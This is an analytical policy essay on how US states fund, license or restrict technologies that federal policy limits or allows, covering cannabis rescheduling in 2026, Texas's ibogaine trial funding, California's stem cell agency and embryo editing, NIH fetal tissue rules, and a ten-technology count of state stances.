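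A Justice Department memo does not bind the next attorney general, and Jeff Sessions withdrew the 2013 memo in January 2018, a few days after recreational sales began in California. Individual prosecutors were then free to bring cases against state-licensed shops, but they did not do so in large numbers. By then, closing the shops would have taken jobs and tax revenue from several states, including some whose senators belonged to the president's party. Cory Gardner, a Republican senator from Colorado, blocked Justice Department nominees until President Trump reassured him.

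Medical programmes have had firmer protection since December 2014, when Congress added a rider to the Justice Department's budget. The rider bars the department from spending money to prevent states from carrying out their own medical cannabis laws. Congress has renewed it in later spending laws. Like the Dickey amendment, the rider is a funding limit, but it applies to enforcement of Congress's own ban.

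In United States v. McIntosh (2016), a federal appeals court in California ruled that the rider stops prosecutions of people who fully comply with their state's medical cannabis law. It does not protect people who break the state's rules, and it does not cover recreational sales. The judges noted that the rider did not make cannabis legal. If Congress left it out of a later spending bill, prosecutors could charge even fully compliant sellers for sales made while it was in force, as long as the usual five-year time limit had not run out.

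### What the prohibition still cost

Federal prohibition made the market more expensive and kept it inside state borders. Tax has probably been the largest cost. In 1981 a court let a Minneapolis drug dealer deduct business expenses, and Congress responded the next year with section 280E of the tax code, which denies such deductions to anyone trafficking in a Schedule I or II drug. The section also applies to state-licensed shops, which can subtract what they paid for the cannabis but not rent, advertising or most wages.

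Suppose a dispensary sells $3 million of cannabis that cost it $2 million, and spends $800,000 on rent, staff and advertising. Its profit is $200,000, and an ordinary company would owe 21 percent of that, or $42,000. Under section 280E, the dispensary owes tax on $1 million instead, so its tax bill is $210,000 and it loses $10,000 for the year.

Banks that accept money from cannabis sales risk money-laundering charges because the sales are federal crimes. In 2014 the Treasury issued guidance on how banks could serve cannabis businesses, including by filing regular reports on them, but most large banks still refuse. Many shops therefore handle a lot of cash, which attracts robbers, and pay high fees for a basic account. The House of Representatives has passed a cannabis banking bill several times, but the Senate never has.

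Federal agents are also more likely to act when cannabis crosses a state line, so each state has its own closed market. Oregon, with a good climate and many growers, has produced far more than its residents can use, while growers in states with poor growing conditions pay for indoor lights and heating. Oregon passed a law in 2019 that would allow exports, but only once the federal government permits or tolerates them.

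These costs limited the trade without stopping it, and customers paid enough to cover them. Stem cell laboratories, by contrast, had nothing to sell, so California had to borrow $3 billion for CIRM. A cannabis market needs a licence and some restraint from federal officers, and then brings in revenue for the state. Recreational sales have raised more than $20 billion in state tax since 2014.

ABC News counted 40 states with medical cannabis programmes in October 2026. Two dozen, plus Washington, D.C., also allowed recreational use. Eight other states allowed only cannabidiol oil or products low in THC, the substance that causes the high. Idaho and Kansas were the only states that banned cannabis entirely.

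### Federal rescheduling in 2026

The April 2026 order moved state-licensed medical cannabis to Schedule III, replacing part of the prohibition with a licensing rule. Operators covered by the order no longer count as traffickers in a Schedule I drug, according to Manatt's *DOJ Reclassifies Medical Marijuana, Launches Broader Rescheduling and Federal Registration Process* (2026). Section 280E does not apply to Schedule III drugs, so registered businesses should be able to deduct their expenses. Taft's *DEA Reschedules FDA-Approved and State-Licensed Medical Marijuana to Schedule III* (2026) explains that recreational cannabis stays in Schedule I, subject to all its federal controls.

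Businesses may generally dispense Schedule III drugs only on a prescription, whereas dispensaries sell to patients who have a doctor's recommendation and a state card, according to Regulatory Oversight's *Partial marijuana rescheduling where things stand* (2026). The order avoids part of this problem by relying on the states' own checks. According to CRB Monitor's *Rescheduling of Medical Marijuana from Schedule I to Schedule III* (2026), a state licence is conclusive proof that a business has state permission, and the DEA must then register the business unless that would be against the public interest.

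On 30 October the DEA registered its first dispensaries, more than 900 of them in Alabama, Florida, Mississippi, South Dakota, Texas, Virginia and West Virginia. None of these states has a large recreational market. ABC News reported that nobody yet knew how the agency would treat the many businesses elsewhere that sell to both patients and recreational customers. Angell (2026) reported in *DEA Is Rejecting Medical Marijuana Businesses That Want Federal Rescheduling Protections* that by 11 November the agency had rejected applicants in at least six states and Washington, D.C.

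The DEA is also separating registered businesses from the rest of the market. Guidance described in *DEA Warns Medical Marijuana Businesses* (Angell, 2026) gave businesses seeking registration until late November to start trading only with companies that had registered or applied in time. In an opinion piece, *DEA's Approach To Marijuana Rescheduling Is Creating Deep Uncertainty*, Gillian Schauer (2026) of the Cannabis Regulators Association, which represents state regulators, warned that many states would not have enough growers, manufacturers and shops to sustain either a federal supply chain or a state-only one. The risk looks greatest in small states, where losing one grower could leave shops without stock. Angell (2026) reported in *DEA's Medical Marijuana Business Restrictions Under Rescheduling* that a Pennsylvania company filed the third legal challenge to the restrictions on 23 November,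 calling them "procedurally invalid".

The wider proposal would move all cannabis to Schedule III. The DEA held a hearing on it over the summer that produced 11 days of transcripts. The agency and its opponents have filed their closing briefs and are waiting for the judge's decision. The opponents argue that procedural faults have undermined the whole proposal (Angell, 2026, *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing*).

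### How far the states caused the change

The Justice Department presented the order as recognition of the states' long record of regulating medical cannabis. The health department's 2023 scientific review, which recommended Schedule III, is better evidence of the states' influence than a press release. The older test for an accepted medical use required adequate, well-controlled studies and a consensus among experts. The review's first test was whether licensed practitioners had wide experience of using the drug under state law. The evidence for this came from state programmes, which had more than 30,000 practitioners and six million patients.

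Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, signed the April order using the attorney general's power to carry out a drug treaty, which avoids the usual hearing. He did not have to follow the 2023 review, but he chose the schedule that fitted it best. Harris Sliwoski's *U.S. joins much of the world in acknowledging medical marijuana* quotes the part of the order that shows this. Documents therefore link the state programmes to the health department's finding, and that finding to the order. The order also relies on the states to define the cannabis it covers.

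There is evidence against giving the states too much credit for the federal move to reschedule cannabis. The governors of Washington and Rhode Island asked the DEA to reschedule it in 2011, but the agency refused in 2016, when about half the states already had medical programmes. The federal test for accepted medical use changed later, under President Biden, who had asked for a review in 2022. President Trump ordered the government to complete the rescheduling in December 2025. Public opinion had also shifted, with support for legalisation rising from about a quarter of Americans in 1996 to about two-thirds in the 2020s. State legalisation was partly a result of that shift, though it may also have sped it up as people living near dispensaries saw no great harm.

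Ibogaine is another reason for caution, because it shows that a president can loosen a drug rule without 40 states going first. No state had a licensed ibogaine market when Trump signed an order in April 2026 to speed up research on psychedelics. The podcaster Joe Rogan said the order followed a text message to the president, according to ABC News' *Trump administration will fund new research on controversial psychedelic drug ibogaine* (2026).

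The states probably shaped what kind of change was possible, while national politics decided when it came. Federal officials could not have designed a registration scheme around state medical licences if those licences had not existed. But the formal ban lasted more than 29 years after California's vote, and it still applies to most adults who use cannabis.

### How Texas came to pay for ibogaine trials

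The Texas programme began as a plan in Kentucky. Bryan Hubbard, who chaired that state's commission on spending opioid settlement money, wanted to put $42 million into ibogaine trials. The plan became politically untenable and Hubbard resigned, then tried Ohio and South Dakota without success. Texas had a budget surplus of almost $20 billion, and its former governor Rick Perry had become an enthusiast for the drug after seeing veterans go to Mexico for treatment. Hardman's *Can a State Fast-Track a Psychedelic Breakthrough?* follows the plan from state to state.

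The scientific evidence for ibogaine is limited. A Stanford team reported in 2024 that veterans with brain injuries improved a great deal after taking the drug at a clinic in Mexico, but the study had no placebo group. Ibogaine can also cause deadly heart rhythms. Very little research on it has been done in the United States for decades, and Texas wanted to fill that gap.

The law took effect in June 2025 and follows the federal rules closely. The Texas Legislature's *Health and Safety Code* requires a consortium to include at least one drug developer, one university and one hospital. Once the state's health commission selects a consortium, a consortium member must file an investigational new drug application (IND) with the FDA and ask the agency for a faster review. Only universities and hospitals may serve as trial sites. The code's rules for doctors who treat patients with ibogaine apply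 only if the FDA approves the drug.

Texas offers no other route to ibogaine. It has not created state clinics or a right to use the drug, and it has not asked its police to ignore illegal use. Katharine Neill Harris, the drug policy fellow at Rice University, told The Texas Tribune that nothing in the bill gave the public access to ibogaine or could look "soft on drugs". This probably explains how the bill passed a legislature that was trying to ban THC products in the same session.

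Proposition 71 gave scientists grants without requiring matching money, but the Texas code forbids the health commission to pay out anything until it has verified that the consortium has received matching money from "sources other than the state". Greg Fonzo, who helps run a psychedelic research centre at the University of Texas at Austin, expected this to be the main difficulty. Fonzo told The Daily Texan that it would be hard to find a company willing to put up that much (*Texas set to invest 50 million into psychedelic research at state university*, 2025).

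The health commission nevertheless awarded the $50 million in late 2025 to UTHealth Houston and the University of Texas Medical Branch, to lead about a dozen institutions in a two-year trial. The programme required an equal sum from non-state sources, according to Texas Medical Center's *UTHealth Houston, in collaboration with UTMB Health, awarded $50 million*. No drug company qualified, and in March 2026 Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick and House Speaker Dustin Burrows announced that Texas would "fully fund" the research itself.

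### Whether Texas law allows it

Harris told The Texas Tribune that the commission should not be able to release the $50 million without the match, so legislators might have to amend the law. The law's text supports this reading, since its ban on paying out unmatched money has no exception and a statement by two political leaders does not change a statute. The legislature could remove the requirement in its next regular session, which begins in January 2027.

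The law is less restrictive than the announcement suggests, because it does not require the match to come from a drug company. The consortium may accept gifts and grants from anyone outside the state government, and Harris suggested in the Dallas Observer's *Texas To Lead, Fund Its Own Psychedelic Trials After Drug Industry Balks* that donors might provide the money. On a plain reading, federal money would also count, since it comes from outside the state government. Trump's order promised at least $50 million to support state investments, and $50 million is the amount Texas needs.

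A donor or a federal grant would not give the consortium the drug developer that the law requires. But the code defines a drug developer broadly enough to include a contract manufacturer, which could make the drug for a fee without risking $50 million of its own. Hiring one seems the most likely way to satisfy the law without changing it, though the state would then bear nearly all the risk it had hoped to share.

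Texas Policy Research's *Texas Moves Forward on Ibogaine Research as Policy Assumptions Shift* objects to Texas funding the research without private partners. The group had supported the bill because private partners would limit what taxpayers could lose, and it took the companies' absence as a warning about the investment. The terms may also have put companies off, since giving Texas a share of the revenue would have made a drug with heart risks and uncertain patents less attractive, even to a company that thought ibogaine would work.

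The legal obstacle here comes from Texas, not from Washington. Federal law doesn't forbid a state to spend $50 million on an authorised trial.

### The federal permissions are still missing

The federal delay is more serious. In October 2026 the FDA (2026) was still asking the public how to design early trials of ibogaine. In November the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a federal agency that funds ambitious medical research, stated that no investigational new drug application existed for clinical research on ibogaine as a treatment for psychiatric conditions in the United States. ARPA-H (2026) announced up to $4.9 million over five years for two teams to prepare the data and drug supplies that such an application needs.

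This is less than a tenth of what Texas has set aside, but it pays for a step Texas has to complete. One team, led by the clinic company Beond, will analyse its experience treating more than 3,000 patients in Mexico. The other, led by Mark Cuban's Cost Plus Drug Company, will work out how to make pure ibogaine in the United States. Both companies have ties to Texas, and Cost Plus might fit the state's definition of a drug developer if it wanted to join.

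Even with an IND, approval would take years, and Harris guessed about ten. Hardman points out that getting a drug approved can cost more than $1 billion, so $50 million, or even $100 million, would pay for only the early stages. An earlier psilocybin study that Texas supported took two and a half years just to get its permissions. The FDA may also refuse approval, as it did in 2024 with MDMA for PTSD after decades of research. If that happens, Texans will have paid for the trials and still have no legal ibogaine.

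Arizona is funding a smaller effort. Its legislature appropriated up to $5 million for clinical trials in the 2025–26 budget, and researchers have five years to spend it, according to AZBio's *ABRC Request for Grant Applications* (2025). The state health department gave the money to the Barrow Neurological Institute in Phoenix for an early trial of ibogaine in people with brain injuries. The trial will have 40 participants, according to the Arizona Medical Association's *Barrow Neurological Institutes Receives Funding to Study Ibogaine for Brain Injuries*, or up to $125,000 of state money per participant.

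Lucid News' *Arizona Allocates $10 Million for Ibogaine Research* reported that private donors had promised another $5 million. A research hospital could apply for the grant directly, and Arizona found a recipient in its first round. The money is enough for one early trial, whereas Texas wanted to get a drug approved and receive a share of the profits. Other states are moving towards the Texas model. On 30 March 2026, Mississippi's governor signed a law to set up an ibogaine consortium that can work with other states' consortia, which would spread the cost.

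### Telling circumvention from paid compliance

Texas's funding and a cannabis dispensary's license both put state authority behind a drug that federal law bans, but they differ most clearly in what happens when a federal agency refuses permission.

| Question | State-funded trials of cannabis or ibogaine | State-licensed cannabis shops before April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the activity stop if a federal agency refuses permission? | Yes | No, because nobody asks |
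| Who can get the drug? | Volunteers in an approved study | Any patient or adult who qualifies under state law |
| Who supplies it? | A source with federal approval | Growers with a state licence |
| Who is in danger if federal enforcement becomes strict? | Nobody who follows the approved plan | Owners, staff, landlords and customers |
| Which way does the money go? | The state pays | The state collects tax |

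Money is the least reliable sign of whether a state is getting around a national drug ban, because a state could subsidise an illegal market or charge fees for a lawful trial. The amount is especially uninformative. Texas is putting $50 million into ibogaine without letting anyone take it outside a federally approved study. Colorado has spent far less on the drug but has gone further around the federal ban. Its voters chose in 2022 to remove state penalties for adults who use ibogaine and certain other natural psychedelics, and to let state regulators consider adding ibogaine to a system of licensed centres that now offer psilocybin.

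A state that funds research within federal law can still weaken a national restriction in the long run. If the Texas trials go well, the FDA could approve ibogaine, and the DEA would then have to move the approved product out of Schedule I. People who support the ban on safety grounds should accept that change because it would follow from new evidence, but those who want the drug to stay illegal whatever the trials find have as much reason to worry about Texas as about Colorado.

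The category can also change without any action by the state. The cannabis sold by Florida's medical dispensaries was a Schedule I drug until April 2026. By the end of October, some dispensaries had federal registrations, though their state licences had not changed.

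## Deciding what not to fund: embryo editing and fetal tissue

California created its stem cell agency, CIRM, to pay for embryo research that the federal government would not support. In 2016 the agency considered gene editing of embryos, and its staff recommended keeping CIRM's own rule against paying for the step that would lead to a baby. So even a state with money and legal power may choose not to fund some of the research that the federal government won't.

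### Editing in the laboratory and editing for a birth

Gene editing changes DNA at a chosen place. The most common tool, CRISPR, combines an enzyme that cuts DNA with a short strand of RNA that guides the enzyme to a matching sequence. When the cell repairs the cut, it may disable the gene or copy in a new version the scientist supplied.

Most gene editing in medicine alters cells in a patient's body, such as blood stem cells, and patients do not pass the changes on to their children. An edit to a very early embryo can reach every cell of the person who develops from it, including the eggs or sperm, so that person's children can inherit the edit. Scientists call this germline editing.

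Scientists can edit an embryo without starting a pregnancy, which would require placing it in a uterus. They can watch it in a dish for a few days to learn what a gene does in early development or how often the editing tool cuts in the wrong place, and then destroy it.

People who give an embryo the moral standing of a human being object to the laboratory work because it destroys embryos, whether or not they are edited. The main objections to starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo are that an unintended cut to the DNA could harm the child, that the edit might reach only some of the child's cells, and that descendants who inherit a mistake never agreed to the risk. People can hold either set of objections without the other, so a restriction meant to satisfy one group may do little for the other.

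In April 2015 scientists in China published the first attempt to edit human embryos, using embryos that could not have developed into babies. CRISPR cut the intended gene in 28 of the 54 embryos they tested, and only a few of those carried the intended repair. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos edited in the hope of making them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

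### Two federal rules

NIH responded to the 2015 experiment within days. Akst's *NIH Opposes Editing Human Embryos* reported that the agency's director, Francis Collins, had ruled out funding research that sought to edit human embryos. His legal grounds, according to AAMC's *NIH Issues Statement Reiterating Ban*, included the Dickey amendment and FDA regulations. NIH continued to fund gene editing in other organisms.

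Collins's statement mostly removed doubt about unusual cases, because the Dickey amendment already barred federal money for research that destroys embryos, and laboratory editing nearly always destroys them. NIH's grant rules still include the refusal to fund embryo editing, alongside the Dickey wording, in *Human Embryo Research and Cloning Ban*. Even if a later director withdrew the refusal, the Dickey amendment would still bar funding for most of this work.

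This limit applies to funding, and scientists with other money continued their research. In 2017 a team at Oregon Health & Science University edited embryos to correct a mutation that causes heart disease, using university money and private foundation grants.

Congress has used the FDA's budget to restrict pregnancies from edited embryos. Since December 2015, the annual spending law has included a rider on trials in which scientists deliberately give an embryo a heritable change. Section 734 of the fiscal 2026 version, the U.S. Congress' *H.R. 5371*, forbids the FDA to spend money acknowledging an application for such a trial and provides that any application "shall be deemed to have not been received".

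A trial can normally begin if the FDA does not respond to an application within 30 days. Under the added sentence, the application is legally treated as never received, so the 30 days never start.

The rider is worded as a funding limit, but in effect it prohibits trials, even those that use no federal money. A university spending state money needs the FDA's permission for a trial, as does a company, and the rider prevents officials from giving it. Business Standard (2025) described embryo editing as banned in the United States, which is correct for pregnancies but too broad for laboratory work.

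Congress also used a budget rider for medical cannabis, with the opposite result. The Justice Department cannot spend money on prosecuting sellers, so sales continue, whereas the FDA cannot spend money on processing applications for embryo-editing trials, so none can begin. A rider's effect therefore depends on whether the activity needs official approval or only needs officials not to interfere.

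The rider lapses unless Congress renews it. A House subcommittee left it out of a draft bill in 2019, but the full committee restored it within weeks. The House included it again in its fiscal 2027 bill, which it passed on 4 June 2026. In *Riders on the Storm Part 1*, the lawyers Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues (2026) thought its inclusion might be a step towards tighter limits, but the provision is more than ten years old. If the rider lapsed, trials would face an ordinary licensing rule, and the FDA could still refuse them as unsafe.

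### What CIRM's advisers recommended in 2016

CIRM's working group on ethical standards held a workshop on gene editing on 4 February 2016, seven weeks after the rider became law. In March CIRM (2016) circulated draft recommendations on the questions that came up.

One question was whether people who had donated embryos had agreed to having them edited. Under CIRM's consent rules, donors were told that scientists might genetically manipulate cells derived from their embryos, but not that they might manipulate the embryos themselves. A couple could have accepted manipulation of the cells but objected to manipulation of the embryos. The staff proposed guidance suggesting that researchers ask future donors for permission to edit, so that scientists could put the embryos to the widest range of uses. This suggests that the staff did not consider embryo editing ineligible for CIRM money.

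They also saw no need for a new oversight body. CIRM already required a local committee to review embryo research, and its own grant reviewers judged the science.

The harder question was whether CIRM should keep its ban on paying to implant a genetically modified embryo for reproduction. In December 2015, an international summit had called clinical use irresponsible until scientists had settled the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus" about the proposed use. Some people at the workshop wanted CIRM to adopt that standard. Others preferred to keep the ban, and the staff agreed with them. Nobody could say how a grant officer would determine whether such a consensus existed, and participants noted that the FDA might be unable to consider these trials anyway.

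CIRM's staff decided that the ban covered only DNA in the cell's nucleus, not the small amount in mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. Children inherit mitochondrial DNA from their mothers, and faults in it can cause severe disease. Scientists hope to prevent this by replacing or repairing the mitochondria in an egg or embryo. But the FDA regards a change to mitochondrial DNA as heritable too, so the rider still blocks clinical trials of these techniques.

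| Activity | NIH money | CIRM money under the 2016 draft | Private money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing cells in a patient's body | Yes | Yes | Yes, with FDA permission |
| Editing an embryo in the laboratory | No | Eligible, with committee review | Yes, where state law allows |
| Starting a pregnancy after editing nuclear DNA | No | No | The FDA cannot permit it |
| Starting a pregnancy after altering mitochondrial DNA | No | CIRM's own ban does not apply, but federal law does | The FDA cannot permit it |

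Participants also asked whether CIRM could stop a grantee from later using a CIRM-funded invention for a banned purpose. For example, a scientist might use state money to develop a way to repair mitochondria, then use the same method to edit the nuclear DNA of an embryo meant for birth. The staff suggested that CIRM could demand its grant back and refuse the scientist any more money. Doing so would have required a new policy and a board decision.

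Such a penalty would deter a university scientist who depends on grants, but it would do little to deter a founder with private backing, who could repay the award and treat it as a cheap loan.

### Why a state funder keeps a ban of its own

The main reason was probably the lack of a route to patients. By 2016 CIRM was under pressure to produce treatments, and a grant to prepare an edited embryo for pregnancy would have paid for a trial that nobody could approve. Controversy alone does not seem to deter the agency. It has funded trials, which the FDA allowed to proceed, of a jCyte treatment that uses cells originally derived from fetal tissue to treat an inherited form of blindness.

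CIRM also had to keep the voters' trust. Proposition 71, which created the agency, had already set a similar limit by barring the use of its bond money for reproductive cloning. CIRM would need a second bond when the first ran out, and voters approved one in 2020 by a little over two percentage points. A state-funded attempt at a gene-edited baby could easily have turned enough of them against the measure to defeat it.

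CIRM gave up little by keeping its ban on funding pregnancies from edited embryos, since the federal rider already kept the procedure out of clinics. The ban is therefore weak evidence that states restrain themselves when they have a real choice. But the rider expires with each year's spending law, while CIRM's rule stays until the agency's board changes it, so the ban would still apply if Congress failed to renew the rider.

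### Private money looks abroad

Private investors have been willing to go further. In August 2025 a company called the Manhattan Project became the first to announce plans to work towards gene-edited babies, according to Michigan Public (2025). It did not disclose its investors or how much it had raised. Lucas Harrington, a founder of the San Francisco venture firm SciFounders, said at the time that the firm was considering starting its own company in the field.

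Harrington later co-founded Preventive. Business Standard, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Preventive had raised about $30 million, with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase among its investors. The company promised not to start human trials until it had established that the method was safe. Because of the American restriction, it was exploring other jurisdictions, including the United Arab Emirates.

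KQED described Preventive as one of a handful of such start-ups in the San Francisco Bay Area. The company is therefore close to CIRM, the country's richest state funder of this kind of biology, but the agency's ban would stop it from paying for the pregnancies Preventive hopes to make possible.

The money has not proved reliable. Manhattan Genomics, formerly the Manhattan Project, closed soon after announcing its scientific advisers in October 2025, and a Californian competitor, Bootstrap Bio, stopped work late that year. The companies blamed money problems and internal conflict, according to an April 2026 WIRED article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society.

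So far, private money has not overcome the rider inside the United States. A company can do years of laboratory work with $30 million, but it needs the FDA's permission to sell a treatment legally to American parents. The rider does not apply to clinics in other countries. A small team produced the edited twins in Shenzhen, and fertility clinics already have much of the equipment. American parents could travel to a foreign clinic for the procedure, as American veterans already travel to Mexico for ibogaine.

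### The end of NIH money for fetal tissue

The federal government created a new funding gap on 22 January 2026, when NIH (2026) announced that it would no longer support research using human fetal tissue from elective abortions. The next day HHS (2026), the health department that oversees NIH, extended the rule to all the research it funds.

Scientists use fetal tissue to study how organs form, to give laboratory mice a human immune system, and to start cell lines that can last for decades. The NIH now restricts funding for this research, but the research remains legal. Ropes & Gray's *NIH Prohibits Use of Federal Funds for Research Involving Human Fetal Tissue* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that tissue from miscarriages and stillbirths stays eligible and that scientists with existing grants may move the money to permitted work within the same project. UCSF's *NIH Fetal Tissue Change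 of Policy*, written for scientists at the Californian public university, likewise describes a rule about NIH funds, not a ban on the research.

NIH argued that newer methods, such as organoids (tiny organ-like structures grown from cells), could replace fetal tissue. It noted that its support for fetal tissue research had fallen steadily since 2019, to 77 projects in fiscal 2024. That decline is ambiguous evidence, because the first Trump administration restricted the research in 2019. An ethics board convened in 2020 advised against funding 13 of the 14 proposals it reviewed. But the decline continued after President Biden lifted the restrictions in 2021, which suggests that some scientists had switched to other methods.

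Ropes & Gray cites scientists who told Nature that tissue from miscarriages is often unusable and that other methods cannot reproduce the complexity of human tissue. The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) objected that the "abrupt ending" of support would undermine the development of new treatments.

A state could afford to replace the money. If each of the 77 projects cost $600,000 a year, roughly the average for an NIH research grant, the total would be about $46 million, or 7 percent of the research budget CIRM approved for 2026–27. But the projects are spread around the country, and some have nothing to do with stem cells, so CIRM could fund only some of them. The laboratories it funds would also have to keep the work separate from anything NIH had paid for, as they did under the Bush policy.

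Time is a bigger problem than money for a state that has no such agency. The Reagan administration stopped federal funding in March 1988, and President Clinton restored it 58 months later. The 2019 restrictions lasted 22 months. Under the Bush limit on stem cell research, the first state grant took 52 months to arrive. At that pace, a state starting from nothing in January 2026 would make its first award in May 2030, more than a year into the next presidential term. Because presidents have reversed this policy so often, a legislature has good reason to wait for the next reversal instead of creating an agency.

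### The pause on new stem cell lines

NIH also limited its support for hESC research on 23 January 2026, when it stopped reviewing applications to add new cell lines to its registry, the list of lines that scientists can study with federal money. The 503 lines already on the list stayed eligible, and more than 200 of them carry mutations linked to disease (NIH, 2026).

While the pause lasts, anyone who derives a new line with state or private money will also need state or private money for later research on it.

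Few scientists will notice the pause on new embryonic stem cell lines at first, because NIH had approved none since December 2023 and applications had been falling as scientists turned to similar cells made from adult tissue. But like the Bush limit, which was far tighter, the pause keeps better new lines off NIH's list of approved lines.

NIH has also asked whether scientists still need hESC at all, inviting comments until 24 April on which research would be impossible without them. Randolph (2026), in *FASEB Comments on NIH RFI on hESC Utility*, reported that a federation of American biology societies had asked the agency to lift the pause. The ISSCR argued that hESC remain the "gold standard" for judging other cells that can become any tissue. Twenty-three opponents of the research called it a "moral blot" on the agency and asked NIH to "permanently end" applications for new lines, according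 to the Washington Examiner's *Anti-abortion Republicans call on NIH to stop human embryonic stem cell research*. In June 2026 NIH still had the pause posted on the registry's website.

The opponents also want NIH to halt the use of existing lines, which would be a wider limit than President Bush's. CIRM could fund Californian scientists instead, but New York no longer has a state programme to fund its scientists.

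## Counting the states that loosen and the states that tighten

If the national government withdraws more support from stem cell research, California may well fund the work again, while other states may ban it. Someone proposing a national restriction would want to know which response is more common. Counting states is one way to find out, though the result depends heavily on which technologies are included.

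### Rules for the count

This section counts each state's stance on each technology separately, so California counts once for cannabis and again for nuclear power, and can be looser on one and stricter on the other. A state is looser if it pays for, licenses or legalises something that national policy restricts, and stricter if it bans or limits something that national policy allows.

A state that funds what the national government already favours is neither loosening nor tightening. Texas, for example, has set aside $350 million for advanced nuclear projects, according to World Nuclear News' *Three US states pave way for new nuclear*, but the national government promotes these reactors too.

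This count includes only laws and programmes in force, because counting bills would greatly overstate what states do. *Follow the Money* reported in 2005 that more than 30 states were considering stem cell legislation. Two years later, Pew Charitable Trusts found that only 16 states had settled on a position, and three of those had merely confirmed that the research was legal.

Each count also needs a date, because national policy can change while a state's policy stays the same. A state with a medical cannabis programme was looser than national policy in March 2026 and roughly in line with it in May, after the federal order on rescheduling. The count below therefore covers only recreational cannabis, which remains in Schedule I.

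Finally, the list of technologies should be fixed before the counting starts, because anyone who adds cases along the way will tend to remember the states that defied Washington. The ten below range from drugs that national law prohibits to foods that national regulators have approved. The list still has a bias that no rule can remove. Nobody thinks to include a technology that every state has ignored, so every rate calculated from the list is too high.

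### Ten technologies

The percentages are shares of the American population in the 2020 census.

| Technology | National policy | Looser states | Stricter states | Date of count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embryonic stem cell research | Funding limit | 7 (29%) | 6 (8%) | 2007 |
| Recreational cannabis | Prohibition | 24 (53%) | 0 | 2026 |
| Supervised use of psilocybin | Prohibition | 3 (4%) | 0 | 2025 |
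| Gain-of-function research | Funding pause | 0 | 1 (6%) | 2025 |
| Reproductive cloning | No ban in statute | 0 | 16 (42%) | 2016 |
| New nuclear plants | Licensing rule | 0 | 8 (18%) | 2026 |
| Car emissions | National minimum standard | 0 | 18 (42%) | 2023 |
| Cultivated meat | Legal after federal approval | 0 | 7 (21%) | 2025 |
| Hydraulic fracturing | Legal | 0 | 5 (22%) | 2025 |
| Weather modification | Legal if reported | 0 | 3 (10%) | 2025 |

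The figure for recreational cannabis comes from the Federation of State Medical Boards' *Medical Marijuana State-by-State Overview* (2026). It has held despite campaigns in several states to dismantle the recreational market (Rockefeller Institute of Government, *Cannabis Policy in 2026*). In November, Massachusetts voters refused to dismantle theirs, and Idaho voters rejected a measure meant to restrict legalisation (Law360, *Mass., Idaho Voters Defeat Anti-Cannabis Ballot Measures*).

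Medical cannabis would have been harder to count. The Federation found 39 states with medical programmes in May 2026, ABC News found 40 in October, and *Medical marijuana*, by the Marijuana Policy Project, which campaigns for legalisation, gives 41. The counts differ mainly in which laws allowing weak cannabis oil they include as medical programmes.

Oregon's voters approved supervised sessions with psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms, in 2020. Colorado followed in 2022 and New Mexico in 2025.

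Gain-of-function research makes a virus or bacterium more infectious or more harmful in order to study how it might evolve. In 2023 Florida banned it on germs that could cause a pandemic. In May 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to pause funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. No state seems to have offered to replace the money.

The cloning figure is from *The New Federalism* (Acosta and Golub, 2016), a survey of state stem cell law. It lists nine states that ban only the cloning of a person and seven whose laws also cover cloning embryos for research, though two of the seven do so only where public money is involved. Congress has never banned human cloning, although the FDA claims the power to stop it.

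Cultivated meat is grown from animal cells in a tank. Federal regulators cleared the first products, both chicken, in 2023. Florida and Alabama banned its sale in May 2024. Indiana, Mississippi, Montana, Nebraska and Texas followed in 2025, though the Indiana and Texas bans last only two years.

Hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, releases oil and gas by pumping water, sand and chemicals into rock at high pressure. Congress exempted most of it from the main federal drinking water law in 2005. Vermont, New York, Maryland and Washington have banned it, and California has stopped issuing permits. Oregon's moratorium expired at the start of 2025.

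Weather modification mostly means seeding clouds to produce rain. Federal law requires operators to report it, and Tennessee, Florida and Louisiana have banned it.

### Why the raw total misleads

The table contains nearly twice as many stricter stances (64) as looser ones (34), but that ratio depends on which technologies are included, so it doesn't show that states are more likely to tighten than to loosen. National policy allows six of the ten technologies, and a state can't be looser than a government that already permits something. Where national law prohibits a technology outright, as with cannabis, a state can add penalties but has little else left to tighten. A different choice of technologies could reverse the result. Cannabis and psilocybin alone give 27 looser stances and no stricter ones, while cultivated meat and fracking give 12 stricter ones and none looser.

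The same effect appears among hallucinogens. Federal law does not control *Salvia divinorum*, a hallucinogenic plant, and more than 20 states have banned it. A legislator worried about hallucinogens can propose banning one that federal law permits, but has almost nothing to add when federal law already bans it.

A better method is to count the states that depart from national policy in whichever direction is open to them. For the four technologies that national policy restricts, the share of states that loosened was 48, 14, 6 and 0 percent, an average of 17 percent. For the six that it allows, the share that tightened was 36, 32, 16, 14, 10 and 6 percent, an average of 19 percent. With so few technologies, the closeness of these averages is partly luck, but they give no sign that American states lean towards either circumvention or strictness. In both groups, more than four in five states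 on average go along with national policy.

The four rows where the national government was already restricting something are the most relevant to a proposed restriction. They contain 34 looser stances and seven stricter ones. Cannabis accounts for 24 of the 34, and without it there are ten looser stances and seven stricter ones.

A funding limit is the only kind of national policy in the table that leaves states fully free to loosen or tighten, since the activity stays legal but loses national funding. Embryonic stem cell research is therefore the only technology with several states on each side. Gain-of-function research has also been under a funding limit since 2025, but one state has banned it and none has funded it in response. Patients and their parents campaigned for stem cell research, while gain-of-function research is not expected to cure a particular child.

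### Counting people instead of states

Weighting by population hardly changes the overall result. The stricter stances cover 1.96 times as many people as the looser ones, compared with a ratio of 1.88 when each state counts once. The average share that loosened a national restriction rises from 17 percent of states to 22 percent of people, and the average share that tightened a permissive policy rises from 19 to 26 percent. Both shares rise because large states, especially California, have more active legislatures. California appears six times in the table, as looser on stem cells and cannabis and as stricter on cloning, nuclear power, car emissions and fracking.

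Counting people instead of states changes individual rows much more. Seven states funded embryonic stem cell research and six restricted it, but the seven have nearly four times as many people as the six.

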